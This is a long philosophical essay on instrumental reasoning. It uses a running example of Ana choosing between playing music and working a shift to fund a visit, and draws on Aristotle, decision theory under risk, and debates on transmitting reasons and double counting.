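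Kiesewetter and Gertken (2020), in *How Do Reasons Transmit to Non-Necessary Means?*, argue against what they call Liberal Transmission, the claim that someone with a final reason to do something has a reason to take any means to it. Suppose the president of a powerful country has a mild headache. She could take a pill, or she could launch a nuclear missile that would instantly kill her and hundreds of thousands of others. Since the missile would end the headache, Liberal Transmission implies that she has a reason to launch it. Similarly, a man who has promised his friend a birthday surprise would have a reason to cut off his own hand and wrap it.

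Defenders of liberal principles usually accept these results and explain why they sound wrong. According to Mark Schroeder, people who mention a reason usually imply that it carries some weight in the decision, so mentioning a hopelessly outweighed reason is misleading even when the reason exists. Kiesewetter and Gertken reply that it doesn't sound odd to say there is a reason to save one valuable painting, even when a thousand others are at stake. They add that even if the speakers agree beforehand that a "reason" need not have any importance, it still sounds false to say that a headache is a reason to launch a missile.

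They propose replacing Liberal Transmission with the principle that reasons pass to necessary means and to the necessary parts of an optimal means. They add that anyone with a final reason to do something has a reason to take *some* means to it, but not necessarily a reason to take each one. Buridan's ass, which starved between two equally attractive piles of hay, had decisive reason to eat a pile but no decisive reason to eat either one in particular. Eating either pile would have been a way of doing what it had reason to do.

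This would help the priority thesis if a reason for a particular action beats an equally strong reason for a kind of action, since Ana has a reason to play music in particular, whereas working may be only one way of doing something she has reason to do. However, Kiesewetter and Gertken's treatment of another case suggests that the music need not win. Suppose someone is stranded on an island and you could reach them by boat or by a long, exhausting swim. Swimming is better than doing nothing, even though it is not the best means. Kiesewetter and Gertken explain this by saying that a reason to take some means is also a reason against taking none. If staying in amounts to doing nothing about the visit, Ana has a reason against it too. They leave open how much weight passes to a means, so their account doesn't show that her reason to play music is stronger.

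The formula already accounts for alternative means, because it includes the probability of achieving the end without the means in question. If Ana would sell the bicycle when she stayed in, raising the chance of the visit from 0.3 to 0.6, then working the shift instead would add only 0.2, and its strength would fall to 4. The president's missile would add nothing to what the pill would do for her headache, and it would destroy a great deal that she presumably cares about. Whether she has some minute reason to launch it makes no difference to what she should choose.

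### If Ana will not make the trip

So far, nothing has depended on what Ana intends to do with her wage. Stephen White argues in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning* that such intentions matter, though not because they create reasons. If a man decides for no good reason to turn every square tile in his bathroom by 90 degrees, his decision doesn't give him a reason to tear up the tiles. Otherwise he could give himself a reason to do a pointless job just by deciding to do it.

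The reason for taking a means must therefore come from whatever makes the end worthwhile. But this creates a different difficulty, which White illustrates by imagining an afternoon on which he could visit his friend Gilly, who lives to the north across a river, or see a Van Gogh exhibition to the south. Both are worth doing, but he has time for only one. He would have to cross the river to see Gilly. Yet if he has settled on the exhibition, crossing the river would waste time, and it seems wrong to say that he has a reason to do it.

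White's solution is to include the purpose in what the agent has a reason to do. The agent has a reason to walk north *in order to see Gilly*, and he would not be acting on it if he walked north for any other purpose. The same goes for excuses. A man who skips a protest to watch *Seinfeld* repeats can't justify his absence by saying that he could not have both attended and visited his mother in hospital. For means that are not strictly necessary, White says that the agent has a reason to take each step of a workable plan as part of carrying out that plan, provided the plan contains no superfluous steps. This condition is needed because a reason to give a toast at a wedding is not a reason to give the toast and then do the Worm on the dance floor.

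Suppose Ana knows that if she works tonight she will spend the money on shoes. According to the formula, the shift doesn't raise the chance of the visit, so it has no derived strength and she should play music. White would agree that she has no reason of this kind to work a shift for the sake of shoes. But he thinks she still has a reason to work in order to visit her sister, because she could still go, even though she is reluctant to.

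The disagreement can affect whether two options tie. Suppose the wage would raise the chance that a visit is possible by 0.625, and Ana thinks it 0.8 likely that she would go if she could. Multiplying these gives the usual rise of 0.5 and a strength of 10. But the 0.2 chance that she wouldn't go is up to her. If she considers working *and going whenever she can*, the rise is 0.625 and the strength is 12.5, which is more than the music's. White does not put numbers on his view, but he objects to letting people's predictions about their own choices set the strength of their reasons. If they did, choosing the worse of two ends would give someone reasons to take the means to it and remove her reasons to take the means to the better one.

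Ana should take a predictable failure of will into account, since it would be unwise to give up her music for a trip she knows she won't take. She should first ask whether she can settle now on going. If she can, she should compare the music with the whole plan, valued at 12.5. If she can't, she should treat her own future choice like any other uncertainty.

White considers an objection modelled on an argument by Judith Jarvis Thomson. A doctor can relieve a dying patient's pain only with a lethal dose of a drug, which the patient wants. Thomson thinks that whether the doctor may give it depends on the patient's condition and wishes, not on whether the doctor secretly wants revenge. Likewise, if Ana works a shift only to escape a noisy neighbour and later uses the money to visit her sister, the shift has contributed as much to the visit as if she had worked for that purpose. This is a good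 reason to leave motives out of the formula. White's principle is more useful for checking that an agent would actually carry out the option she is weighing.

### Whether instrumental desires are separate states

Many philosophers deny that Ana has a desire for the shift in addition to her desire for the visit, though it is natural to talk as if she did. According to Smith, an instrumental desire is just a non-instrumental desire and a belief about means, suitably related. Nomy Arpaly and Tim Schroeder call instrumental desires mere manifestations of a person's intrinsic desires and beliefs, and Sinhababu argues that combinations of a desire and a belief about means should not count as desires at all.

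Cox (2020), in *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief*, defends the reduction but rejects a popular argument for it. Jane wants to stay healthy and believes that exercise is a means to health. If she is fully rational, she must want to exercise, so wanting to exercise might seem to consist just in having that desire and belief and being rational. Cox replies that "fully rational" is ambiguous. If it means that Jane meets every requirement of rationality, then wanting to exercise is part of what makes her rational, just as paying taxes is part of what makes a person law-abiding, so her rationality can't be part of what makes her want to exercise. If it means only that she is disposed to meet the requirements, then she could have the disposition and still not want to exercise.

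Cox thinks a better argument starts from the fact that people's desire for a means vanishes when they stop wanting the end or stop believing that the means will help them get it. If the desire for the means were a separate state, it could outlast its cause, as a fire can outlast the match. Cox concedes that it might depend on its cause continuously, as a light depends on a switch. But then we should expect the connection to fail occasionally and leave stray desires behind, and Cox says that nobody has observed any. A separate desire would also be redundant, since a rational person who wants the visit and believes that working will help is already disposed to work.

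Pruss (2010), in *Instrumental desire*, turns this redundancy into an objection. Suppose a perfectly rational person wants an end with a certain strength and is sure that some means is both necessary and sufficient for it. Her desire for the end and her belief about the means already motivate her to take the means with that same strength. A separate desire for the means would add to this motivation, making it stronger than her desire for the end warrants. That would be irrational, so a perfectly rational person has no such extra desire. In Ana's case, her desire for the visit and her belief about the wage already give her a pull of 10 towards the shift. A separate desire for the shift would add another 10, and she would go to work when she ought to see her options as tied.

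The weak step is the assumption that a separate desire must *add* motivation. Heath White (a different philosopher from Stephen White) denies this in a comment on Pruss's post, comparing desires with beliefs. A person who believes p, and believes that p implies q, may come to believe q. Nobody concludes that her belief in q is merely the first two beliefs combined, or that it makes her surer than her evidence warrants. Similarly, a desire for a means might pass on the force of the desire for the end without adding any of its own. Pruss grants in reply that the notion of motivation is obscure.

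Opponents of the reduction also point to memory. A shopper may remember that she wants eggs, milk and honey without remembering what she wanted the milk for. If wanting milk were just wanting something else and believing that milk would help, she would seemingly have to recall that desire and belief to recall that she wanted milk. A reductionist can answer that the underlying desire and belief dispose her to think of milk when she is in the shop. This is possible, but it is a more complicated explanation than saying she stored the desire for milk and retrieved it.

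The CoffeeWorld case is a more direct challenge. A man wants pleasure, believes that a café called CoffeeWorld sells pleasant coffee, and so wants to go there next week. A friend then tells him that the coffee is awful. He believes her but doesn't connect the news with his plans. He says no when someone asks whether CoffeeWorld sells pleasant coffee, but yes when someone later asks whether he wants to go next week. He still desires the means after losing his belief about it, so the desire can't consist partly in the belief.

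A reductionist might say that he now wants to go for its own sake. But he would lose the desire as soon as he noticed that going no longer had any point, which is not how people treat their final ends. The reductionist might instead say that he merely still intends to go. We can rule this out by supposing that CoffeeWorld is in a distant country he never expects to see. He could keep daydreaming about a visit after learning that the coffee is awful, without ever having intended to make one. The reductionist's best remaining option may be to say that part of his mind retains the old belief, which guides his answer about next week. That would save the theory, but it would require him to have contradictory beliefs about the coffee.

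CoffeeWorld describes exactly the kind of stray desire that Cox says nobody has observed. It also bears on another of Pruss's arguments. Pruss assumes that people have an instrumental desire only while they believe that its object is a means to something they want. Pruss then argues that, because mental states have inertia, a separate desire would briefly outlast that belief, which contradicts the assumption, so the desire is not separate. Someone persuaded by CoffeeWorld accepts the inertia and rejects the assumption instead. The example is invented, but most people will recognise the experience of crossing town for an errand that they already know, in some sense, has become unnecessary. The case for separate desires is therefore stronger, although Cox is right that the question is ultimately empirical.

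The dispute affects how felt strength and derived strength can differ. Suppose Ana feels a pull of strength 14 toward the shift, but the visit and her beliefs support only 6. If her desire for the shift is a separate state, that desire can itself be too strong, perhaps because it formed when she thought the fare was cheaper and never adjusted. If the desire is nothing over and above its basis, there is no separate state to be too strong, so the extra pull must come from somewhere else. She may be overestimating how much the money would help, she may like having cash for its own sake, or her desire for the visit and her belief about the money may not be combining as they should.

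If Ana's desire is stronger than its purpose warrants, she needs to check it against that purpose. If her estimate is false, she needs better information, and if she likes cash itself, she has sorted her ends wrongly. But the dispute doesn't affect the shift's derived strength, which on either view depends on the visit and on how much the shift raises the chance of it happening. Reductionists and their opponents can therefore describe the connection between the shift and the music in the same way.

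### Strengths without exact values

The calculations so far have used a strength of exactly 20 for the visit. Derek Baker, in *The Verdictive Organization of Desire*, doubts that desires have determinate strengths. When a desire's power to move someone doesn't match its felt intensity, which Burdman argues can happen, there may be no fact about which of two things she wants more.

If Baker is right, Ana may only be able to say that the visit's strength lies between 16 and 24. The shift's derived strength then lies between 8 and 12. If the music has a strength of exactly 10, it is not definitely stronger than the shift, definitely weaker, or definitely equal. The priority thesis applies to options that are equally strong, so a defender would have to say whether this case counts as equal strength.

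Some comparisons are still exact. If selling the bicycle would raise the chance of the visit by 0.25 and taking the shift would raise it by 0.5, the shift is twice as strong a means as the sale, whatever the visit is worth. Indeterminacy is a problem when the options serve different final ends, as when Ana chooses between the shift and the music.

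## Choosing when the two ends are equally strong

Ana has sorted her ends and found that the music and the shift both have strength 10. She wants the music for its own sake and the money only for the sake of the visit, and she now has to decide whether that difference matters. The oldest argument that it does comes from Aristotle.

### Aristotle on means and ends

In the *Topics*, Aristotle ranks health above gymnastics, which people desire for the sake of something else. He also says that people generally think an end more desirable than the means to it, and a means closer to the end more desirable than a more distant one. The *Nicomachean Ethics* opens by ranking the ends of crafts in the same way. Bridle-makers serve riders, and riders in an army serve its general, whose end is victory. Victory is preferable to a good bridle because people want the bridle for the sake of victory.

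These examples compare a means with an end it serves, but Ana's shift does not serve the music. Aristotle's reason for preferring victory to a bridle would also rank the visit above her wage. But it does not rank the music above her wage, just as it does not rank health above bridles.

Under the formula for derived strength, a means to a single end can't be stronger than that end, because it can't raise the end's probability by more than 1. The wage therefore can't exceed the visit's strength of 20, and it would reach 20 only if it turned an impossible visit into a certain one. So the priority thesis isn't needed to explain why Ana would rather have the visit than the wage.

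Two other comparisons in the *Topics* come closer to Ana's case. Aristotle says we desire justice in our friends for itself, even if they live in India and it makes no difference to us, but desire justice in our enemies only so that they will do us no harm. He ranks justice in friends higher, although justice in enemies is not a means to it. He also ranks friendship above wealth, which nobody prizes for itself. So he does sometimes put a final end above a means to something else. But he doesn't say the two ends were equally strong to begin with, and most people would think friendship matters more than wealth anyway.

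Later in the *Ethics*, Aristotle calls what people seek for itself "more complete" than what they seek for the sake of something else. Wealth is incomplete in this sense. People choose honour and pleasure for themselves but also for the sake of happiness, and they choose happiness only for itself. This ranking covers ends that don't serve each other, so the music would be more complete than the wage. However, Aristotle uses completeness to identify the highest good, and he doesn't suggest that people should always choose a more complete end over a less complete one.

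Aristotle argues in the *Topics* that a means to a greater end can be more desirable than a lesser end. Suppose happiness has strength 30, health has strength 10 and whatever produces health has strength 5. Aristotle assumes that what produces happiness exceeds what produces health by as much as happiness exceeds health. If we treat the excess as a ratio, as his phrase "proportional sum" suggests, what produces happiness is three times as strong as what produces health. Its strength is therefore 15, which is greater than health's 10, even though people want health for itself.

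Aristotle draws this conclusion only for cases in which the greater end exceeds the lesser one by more than the lesser one exceeds its own means. Ana's case is on the boundary, because the visit is twice as strong as the music, and the music is twice as strong as a means that would raise its chance by 0.5. The shift raises the chance of the visit by the same amount, so by the same reasoning it is exactly as strong as the music. Aristotle does not discuss the boundary, but nothing in the calculation favors the music.

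He also advises anyone who sees no superiority on either side to look at the consequences and prefer whatever leads to the greater good. That would favour the shift, since the music leads to nothing further. The *Topics* is a handbook for debaters, and Aristotle tells them to direct their arguments to "whatever purpose you require". The book shows that someone arguing for the music can appeal to its being a final end, but not that this appeal must succeed when the shift is equally strong.

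### Whether dependence makes an end weaker

The ranking of health above gymnastics suggests a more general argument for the priority thesis, which applies even when the means serves some other end:

1. The money matters to Ana only because the visit does, while the music matters to her on its own account.
2. When two things are equally strong, one that matters only because of something else should give way to one that matters on its own account.
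3. So Ana must prefer the music.

The first premise is true by definition. Raz describes derivative reasons as reasons we have because of other reasons to do something else, and Ana's reason to work is derivative in this sense. The second premise is harder to defend. A borrowed ten-pound note buys as much as an earned one until the lender asks for it back. Similarly, Ana's reason to work the shift would lose its strength if her sister moved abroad, but until then its being derivative makes no difference to how much it counts.

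A defender might reply that a means should count for less because it depends on another end. Suppose Ana takes 10% off the strength of a means for every step between it and the final end. Her employer offers to pay her with either a train ticket or cash, which she would use to buy one. Each would raise the chance of the visit by 0.5. The ticket is one step from the visit and would count as 9 (10 × 0.9), while the cash is two steps away and would count as 8.1 (10 × 0.9 × 0.9). Aristotle, who prefers the nearer of two means, would also rank the ticket first.

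Suppose the ticket is valid only on certain days, so it would raise the chance by only 0.46. After the deduction it would count as 8.28 (0.46 × 20 × 0.9), still more than the cash. Ana would take the ticket and make the visit less likely, without gaining anything else she wants. A deduction for dependence can therefore make her less likely to achieve the end that gives the means its value.

The priority thesis avoids this problem if it only breaks ties. When the strengths are equal, Ana loses nothing on average by always choosing the music or by always choosing the shift. The defender therefore can't support the tie-breaking rule by arguing that Ana would lose something by ignoring it. It would also be strange to call her irrational for taking the cash when the cash and the ticket were equally likely to get her to her sister.

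### Security and caution

Another argument for the priority thesis is that Ana can be sure of the music:

1. If Ana stays in, she is certain to get something she wants for its own sake.
2. If she works, she may get nothing that she wants for its own sake.
3. When two options are equally strong, a rational agent must prefer the safer one.
4. So Ana must prefer the music.

Most decision theorists would reject the third premise. Briggs (2015), in a review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality*, calls expected utility theory "the reigning orthodoxy" in the field. The theory ranks options by the average value of their outcomes, weighted by probability, so a guaranteed 10 and a 50% chance of 20 rank equally.

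Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, argues that this leaves out part of means-end reasoning. In one of her examples, which is very close to Ana's choice, an agent can take an action that guarantees something she desires somewhat, or one that might lead to something she desires strongly. Even when she knows how much she wants each thing and how likely she is to get it, she must still decide how much risk of a worse result to accept for a chance at a better one. Buchak's character Bob would get as much pleasure from a second $50 as from a first, but he would rather have $50 for certain than toss a coin for $100. Expected utility theory can represent this preference only by treating the second $50 as worth less to him.

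For an option with two possible outcomes, Buchak starts with the value of the worse outcome, u₁, and adds a share of the improvement that the better outcome, u₂, would bring:

V = u₁ + r(p)(u₂ − u₁)

Here p is the probability of the better outcome, and the function r represents the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. For a cautious agent, r(p) is smaller than p. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, reports that Buchak's usual example is r(p) = p². This values the option at the average of the worse result from two imagined independent tries.

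Suppose Ana is cautious in this way and the visit is impossible without the wage. The shift is worth 0.25 × 20 = 5, as in the earlier example of a cautious agent, so she should prefer the music. Two variations show that this preference comes from her caution rather than from a priority for the final end.

First, suppose Ana's friends are planning to play music outdoors tonight. She would enjoy joining them for its own sake, at strength 20, but there is a 0.5 chance that rain will stop them. If she waits for them, she can do nothing else with the evening. If Ana is cautious, she values this option at 5 too, and plays at home. She treats an uncertain final end that she would serve directly the same way she treats the shift.

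Second, suppose the visit is possible without the wage, and working would raise its chance from 0.3 to 0.8, as in the earlier calculation. If Ana stays in, she gets at least 10 from the music, with a 0.3 chance of another 20 from the visit. Her cautious value for staying in is 10 + 0.09 × 20 = 11.8. If she works, she has a 0.8 chance of 20, which she values at 0.64 × 20 = 12.8, so the same cautious person should now go to work. When working raises the chance by 0.5, someone who squares the probabilities should choose the music if the starting chance is below 0.25 and the shift if it is above 0.25. This threshold does not depend on whether an end is final.

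In the *Topics*, Aristotle also treats being "more lasting or secure" as a ground for preference separate from being desired for itself.

Even Buchak's theory doesn't require everyone to be cautious. A bolder person might use the square root of the probability, value the shift at about 14.1 when the visit is impossible without it, and go to work. Thoma goes further, arguing that instrumental rationality can't require an agent to act on her attitude to risk if she could have had a different one and been just as rational. On this view, even a cautious Ana could go to work tonight without making a mistake.

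Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. According to Thoma, Pettigrew does this by including the gamble in the description of the outcome. Ana might think it worse to end up with neither music nor visit after giving up a safe evening than through no choice of her own. If she gave the first outcome a value of −10, the shift's ordinary expected utility would be 5 (0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10). The options would then no longer tie, and the priority thesis would not apply.

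The two sides disagree about how to count risk, but neither gives extra weight to final ends. On Buchak's view, as Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, an improvement in any possible outcome must count in favour of an option, though not necessarily in proportion to that outcome's probability. A better visit would therefore count in favour of the shift, just as a better song would for staying in.

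Some people want certainty for its own sake. Thoma imagines someone who turns down a free coffee that would arrive only if it rained, because she so dislikes not knowing what she will get. If Ana wants certainty for its own sake at strength 2, staying in is worth 12, so she should stay in. But then she has an additional final end that favours staying in, so the two options were never equally strong.

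Caution also matters less if Ana faces many similar choices. Thoma retells the economist Paul Samuelson's story about a colleague who refused a coin toss that would win him $200 or lose him $100, but said he would accept a hundred of them. Suppose Ana could choose on each of several evenings between a safe 10 and an independent 0.5 chance of something worth 20. With squared probabilities, a single gamble is worth 5. Two gambles considered together are worth 12.5, or 6.25 each, and a hundred are worth about 9.4 each. The more evenings she considers together, the less reason caution gives her to choose the music. Thoma argues that people who stick to their plans and include everything relevant in their decisions will behave much like ordinary expected utility maximisers, even if they are cautious about single gambles.

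The music also comes sooner. But if Ana cares less about next month than about tonight, the strength of the visit should already reflect this. If the visit is worth 20 to her now, she shouldn't reduce that number again because she has to wait.

### Keeping options open

Uncertainty can also make an instrumental end look more important than a final one. Money is useful because people can decide later how to spend it, and this flexibility is worth most when they don't know which of their plans will work out.

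Suppose Ana would like to visit either her sister or an old friend, and each trip has strength 20. Tonight's wage would pay for one trip, and she can't afford either without it. Each trip has an independent 0.5 chance of still being possible next month, and she will know which are possible before she has to buy a ticket. The chance that both fall through is 0.25, so the wage gives her a 0.75 chance of a trip. That makes the shift worth 15 (0.75 × 20), so she should work. Even with squared probabilities, the shift would be worth 11.25 (0.5625 × 20), still more than the music.

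If she had to choose one trip tonight, the shift would be worth only 10, so being able to wait adds 5. Waiting would add nothing if the trips were either both possible or both impossible, for example because both depended on whether the railways went on strike. With three independent trips the shift would be worth 17.5, but it could never be worth more than 20, however many trips she added, because she can afford only one.

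The wage gets all of its strength from the trips, so Ana's preference for it over a certain evening of music doesn't show that she values money for its own sake or that instrumental ends sometimes have priority. If she has already included every possible use of the wage in the shift's strength of 10, its flexibility gives her no further reason to work.

### Honouring an end

The arguments so far have concerned how well each evening would promote what Ana wants. A defender of the priority thesis might say that she should also honour what she wants. Someone who promotes honesty tries to bring about as much of it as possible and might tell one lie to prevent five. Someone who honours honesty refuses to lie even then. This distinction suggests another argument:

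1. By playing music, Ana honours something she wants for its own sake.
2. By working, she only promotes something she wants for its own sake.
3. When two options promote an agent's ends equally well, she must prefer one that also honours an end.
4. So Ana must prefer the music.

Aristotle comes close to this thought when he says that we prize friendship for itself, even if nothing else is likely to come of it. The thought is most persuasive for ends like friendship. Suppose a woman has promised to spend the evening with a friend but could earn money instead, and the two ends are equally strong. If she regarded the choice as a toss-up, we might think she did not understand what friendship involves.

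But the argument does not apply so easily to Ana. Giving up a free evening to earn the fare is a way of showing that her sister matters to her, and it may honour her sister more than spending the evening at home would honour music. Many final ends also don't call for honour at all. If a man wants a hot bath for its own sake but goes to work instead, he shows no disrespect.

If Ana does care about honouring an end, this should affect the strengths. Suppose she thinks a musician ought to play whenever she can, and her desire to live up to this has strength 1. Staying in is then worth 11. If she also has a desire of strength 3 to show her devotion to her sister, the shift is worth 13. The options no longer tie, and she should go to work.

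The defender could treat honouring as a limit on what people may do to get good results, rather than as something that has a strength. But such a limit would apply whether or not the two options were equally strong. The honest person in the example refuses to lie even when lying would do more for honesty. The limit would therefore support a ranking of ends by kind, not merely a rule for breaking ties.

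### The argument for indifference

Opponents of the priority thesis can argue as follows:

1. The shift's strength of 10 already reflects the fact that the money matters only because of the visit, and the chance that the visit won't happen.
2. The shift compares unfavourably with the music in no other way.
3. If Ana marked the shift down for either of these facts, she would count that fact twice.
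4. So she has no ground on which she must prefer the music, and she may do either.

The first premise follows from the formula for derived strength, so defenders of priority have to attack the second, by showing that the shift has some defect that the formula leaves out.

The argument is more persuasive once we look at what Ana might end up with. Using the same probabilities as before, the visit could turn out in three ways:

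| What happens to the visit | Chance | Value if Ana stays in | Value if Ana works |
|---|---|---|---|
| It happens whether or not she works | 0.3 | 30 | 20 |
| It happens only if she works | 0.5 | 10 | 20 |
| It doesn't happen even if she works | 0.2 | 10 | 0 |

Whether she stays in or works, the evening is worth 16 on average, and each option has a 0.5 chance of turning out better than the other by 10. According to Thoma, even most critics of expected utility theory accept that an agent shouldn't choose an option that is worse in some circumstances and better in none. That principle doesn't rule out either option.

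Ana wants everything in the last two columns for its own sake. The music contributes 10 when she stays in, and the visit contributes 20 when it happens. The money contributes nothing directly, since she wants it only for its effect on the chances. A rule of preferring final ends to instrumental ones therefore does not apply to these outcomes.

A defender could object that the table shows only what Ana gets, not how she gets it. On this view, serving a final end directly is in some way better, even if the outcomes are equally good. To test this, we need two options that differ only in directness.

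The outdoor music provides one. It gives Ana a 0.5 chance of something worth 20, and so does the shift if the visit is impossible without it. Neither option is safer, and we can suppose that she would find out about the rain and the visit at the same time. If directness matters, she must prefer to wait for her friends. Many people would probably be inclined to agree, but they may be imagining that the shift would be dull, or that more could go wrong with a visit than with an evening outdoors. The strengths and probabilities already account for both. Once we set these possibilities aside, it is hard to see why Ana would be irrational to choose the shift. She may like getting things directly for its own sake, but then she has another final end and the options don't tie.

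Ana can also use the outdoor music to check whether she is discounting the shift twice. If the visit is impossible without the wage, a cautious person values the shift at 5 because she squares the 0.5 chance. Someone who discounts twice also reaches 5, because she starts from the correct figure of 10 and halves it again on the grounds that the money is only a means and might not help. But the cautious person values the outdoor music at 5 as well, whereas the person who discounts twice values it at 10, because it is not a means to anything. If Ana marks down only the shift, she should suspect a mistake.

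### What equality requires on each reading

The answer to the question of priority depends on which kind of equality Ana has in mind.

Suppose first that she feels an equal pull of 10 towards the music and the shift. The shift's derived strength may still be 6 or 14, depending on how much the wage would help. If it is 6, she is required to prefer the music. If it is 14, she would be mistaken to prefer the music. In both cases, the fact that one end is final matters only for identifying which pull she needs to check against a further end.

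She may not know which of these figures is right. If she thinks 6 and 14 are equally likely, the shift's average strength is 10 and she is back to a tie. If she has learned from experience that cash tends to attract her more than it should, she might put a probability of 0.75 on 6 and 0.25 on 14. The average is then 8, and she should choose the music. A habit of favouring final ends could therefore serve her well, but only as a correction for her own bias. Someone who tended to neglect the future might need the opposite habit.

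If the two options have equal derived strength, Ana may prefer the music, prefer the shift, or be indifferent. Smith's coherence requirement doesn't count against indifference, since Ana gives the shift the weight that her desire for the visit supports. If Harcourt is right to doubt that requirement, Ana has fewer constraints.

The same is true if Ana is cautious, as long as the options tie after she allows for risk. Suppose that the visit is impossible without the wage and has strength 40. If she squares probabilities, the shift is worth 10 (0.25 × 40) instead of 20. This figure already includes her caution, so she can't appeal to it again to show that she must choose the music. The same reasoning applies to the claim about reasons. If the facts give her equally strong reasons for each option once risk is given its proper weight, she has sufficient reason for either.

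On Aristotle's reading, the two goods only seem roughly equal at first. The fact that people want one of them for its own sake can then be an advantage, and if it is the only advantage anyone can find, his rule requires us to prefer that good. This is plausible for health and gymnastics. If a man wants gymnastics only for his health, gymnastics offers him nothing that health does not, and he would be mistaken to prefer it.

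But Ana's shift has its own advantage, since it may lead to something she wants more than the music. The same is true of nearly every instrumental end that is as strong as a final end. A means rarely takes its end from impossible to certain, so it can usually match a final end of strength 10 only by serving an end stronger than 10, or several ends whose strengths add up to more than 10. So when someone favors the final end because people want it for its own sake, the opponent can nearly always reply that the instrumental end leads to something better.

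Until Ana works out how the two advantages compare, she may let the first one guide her, especially if she has little time to think. But if she later works out that the shift is worth 14 and still insists on the music because the money is only a means, her preference is a mistake.

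## Counting each final end only once

Ana can also make the opposite mistake and give a means too much weight, by adding its strength to that of the end it came from. Such double counting is easy because a means and its end look like separate advantages on a list. Ana might write down that working would earn her money and that it would make the visit likelier, without noticing that she wants the money only for the visit.

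### How double counting reverses a choice

Suppose the shift would raise the chance of the visit by 0.4 instead of 0.5. The shift's derived strength is then 8 (0.4 × 20), while the music still has strength 10.

| | Stay in | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 10 | 0 |
| Better chance of the visit | 0 | 8 |
| Correct total | 10 | 8 |
| Money, counted again | 0 | 8 |
| Total with double counting | 10 | 16 |

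Ana should stay in, but if she counts the money separately she will go to work. The error gets worse as she lists more steps. If she also gives 8 to the train ticket she would buy, the shift scores 24, although it is no more likely to get her to her sister. She can check her scoring by splitting one step of the same plan into two. If the score rises, she is counting something more than once.

Double counting can also make an option look worse than it is. In the choir example, the risk of singing badly after a late night reduced the shift's strength from 10 to 7, so Ana should work if the music has strength 6. If she subtracts 3 for being tired and another 3 for singing badly, she gets 4 and wrongly stays in. She should subtract something for tiredness only if she also dislikes being tired for its own sake.

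The priority thesis would not protect Ana against double counting, though a defender might say that a preference for final ends protects people against this error. The thesis applies only when the strengths are equal, and Ana's mistaken scores are 10 and 16, so it would not stop her from going to work. If she scores the options correctly, there is no error for the preference to offset.

### Recovery and the hacksaw

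In the *Topics*, Aristotle gives the rule that more good things are more desirable than fewer, but objects that if we value one good for the sake of another, the two together are no more desirable than the second alone. For example, recovering health and being healthy are together no more desirable than being healthy, because we want to recover for the sake of being healthy. He also notes that a larger number of goods isn't always more desirable, since happiness together with something that isn't good may be more desirable than justice and courage.

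Recovery still matters a great deal to someone who is ill. But suppose two people will both be healthy next year, one because she recovered from an illness and the other because she never had it. The first has recovery as an extra item on her list of goods, but this doesn't make her better off than the second.

The same is true of a prisoner who wants a hacksaw only in order to escape. He might get the hacksaw, find that it doesn't work and stay in prison. He might get it and escape. Or he might escape without it. If his desire to escape has strength 20, these outcomes are worth 0, 20 and 20 to him. Adding 12 for the hacksaw itself would make them 12, 32 and 20. But having the hacksaw doesn't make staying in prison any better for him, and escaping with it is no better than escaping without it.

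This mistake could keep him in prison. Suppose he can try the hacksaw, which gives him a 0.6 chance of escaping, or try a door that has a 0.9 chance of being unlocked. The hacksaw plan is worth 12 and the door plan 18. If he counts the hacksaw as a gain but doesn't count the unlocked door as one, he will score the hacksaw plan at 24 and choose it.

Escaping may also be only a means, if the prisoner wants to escape only so that he can be with his wife and children. In that case he should score the time with his family and leave out the escape. Someone might object that the prisoner wants this time only because it would make his life good. But if a good life consists in getting what he wants for its own sake, he must want something more specific than a good life. That could plausibly be time with his family, because he might be glad of it on his deathbed even if everything else had gone wrong.

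The prisoner can want the hacksaw while he is planning, with a derived strength of 12, as long as he doesn't add this to the value of being free. Some people conclude from such cases that he never really wanted it, but the argument doesn't require this. Pruss's argument about added motivation concerned how strongly such a want would move him, whereas the hacksaw case concerns what he has gained at the end.

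### Load-bearing and derivative reasons

Philosophers often compare deciding what to do to using a balance, where reasons for an action go in one pan, like marbles, and reasons against it go in the other. Several kinds of case show that reasons can overlap, so a reason doesn't always add its own weight as a marble would.

Suppose you could give a treat to a dog called Pearl. The treat would make her happy, make her very happy, and make a sentient creature happy on a Tuesday. Each of these facts is a reason to give her the treat. But if her cholesterol gave you a slightly stronger reason not to, adding the fact about Tuesday wouldn't change which side was stronger.

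Or suppose that pressing a button would give Bill two vaccines against the same disease, either of which would fully protect him. The fact that he would get the first vaccine is a reason to press the button, and so is the fact that he would get the second, but these two reasons together are no stronger than either alone.

One response distinguishes load-bearing reasons, which contribute the weight, from derivative reasons, which are reasons only because of their connection to load-bearing ones. The load-bearing reason to press the button is that doing so would protect Bill. In Ana's case, the load-bearing reason is that the shift would make the visit more likely, and the fact that it would earn her money is a derivative reason.

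A single derivative reason can depend on several load-bearing ones. Suppose you can go to the shop to buy doughnuts that both you and your mother would enjoy. If your enjoyment has strength 3 and hers 4, the trip is worth 7, and counting both is not double counting. If your mother rings to say she doesn't want one, the trip is still worth 3. Ana's shift at her friend's café was similar, since it helped both the visit and the café.

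A rival view holds that overlapping reasons represent one cluster of facts, and that the cluster is what matters. This also prevents double counting, but it doesn't explain why some facts belong in the cluster and others don't. Ana needs to know that the money is in the cluster because of the visit, or she won't know what to do with it if the visit is cancelled.

Load-bearing reasons must be specific enough to separate different benefits, but not so specific that they split one benefit into several, and it can be hard to say which reasons meet this standard. If the only load-bearing reason is that an action would prevent the suffering of a sentient being, then the reasons to vaccinate Bill and to vaccinate Bob would seem to overlap, since both derive from it. Having a separate load-bearing reason for each person would fix this, but it would still treat the benefits of two vaccines that protect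 Bill against different diseases as overlapping, when they don't.

Ana could count the same value twice when she lists her final ends. Suppose the visit has a strength of 20, made up of 15 for seeing her sister and 5 for seeing her niece. She can list either the visit at 20, or seeing her sister at 15 and seeing her niece at 5. If she lists all three, she will value the visit at 40.

Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, proposes adding up only the non-redundant weights of basic reasons. Counting only basic reasons handles cases like running in the heat and the rain. The heat and the rain may each be a reason not to run, but together they may be a weaker reason than either alone, because the rain makes the heat less unpleasant. They matter only because they would make the run miserable, so the runner should count the misery instead of the heat and the rain.

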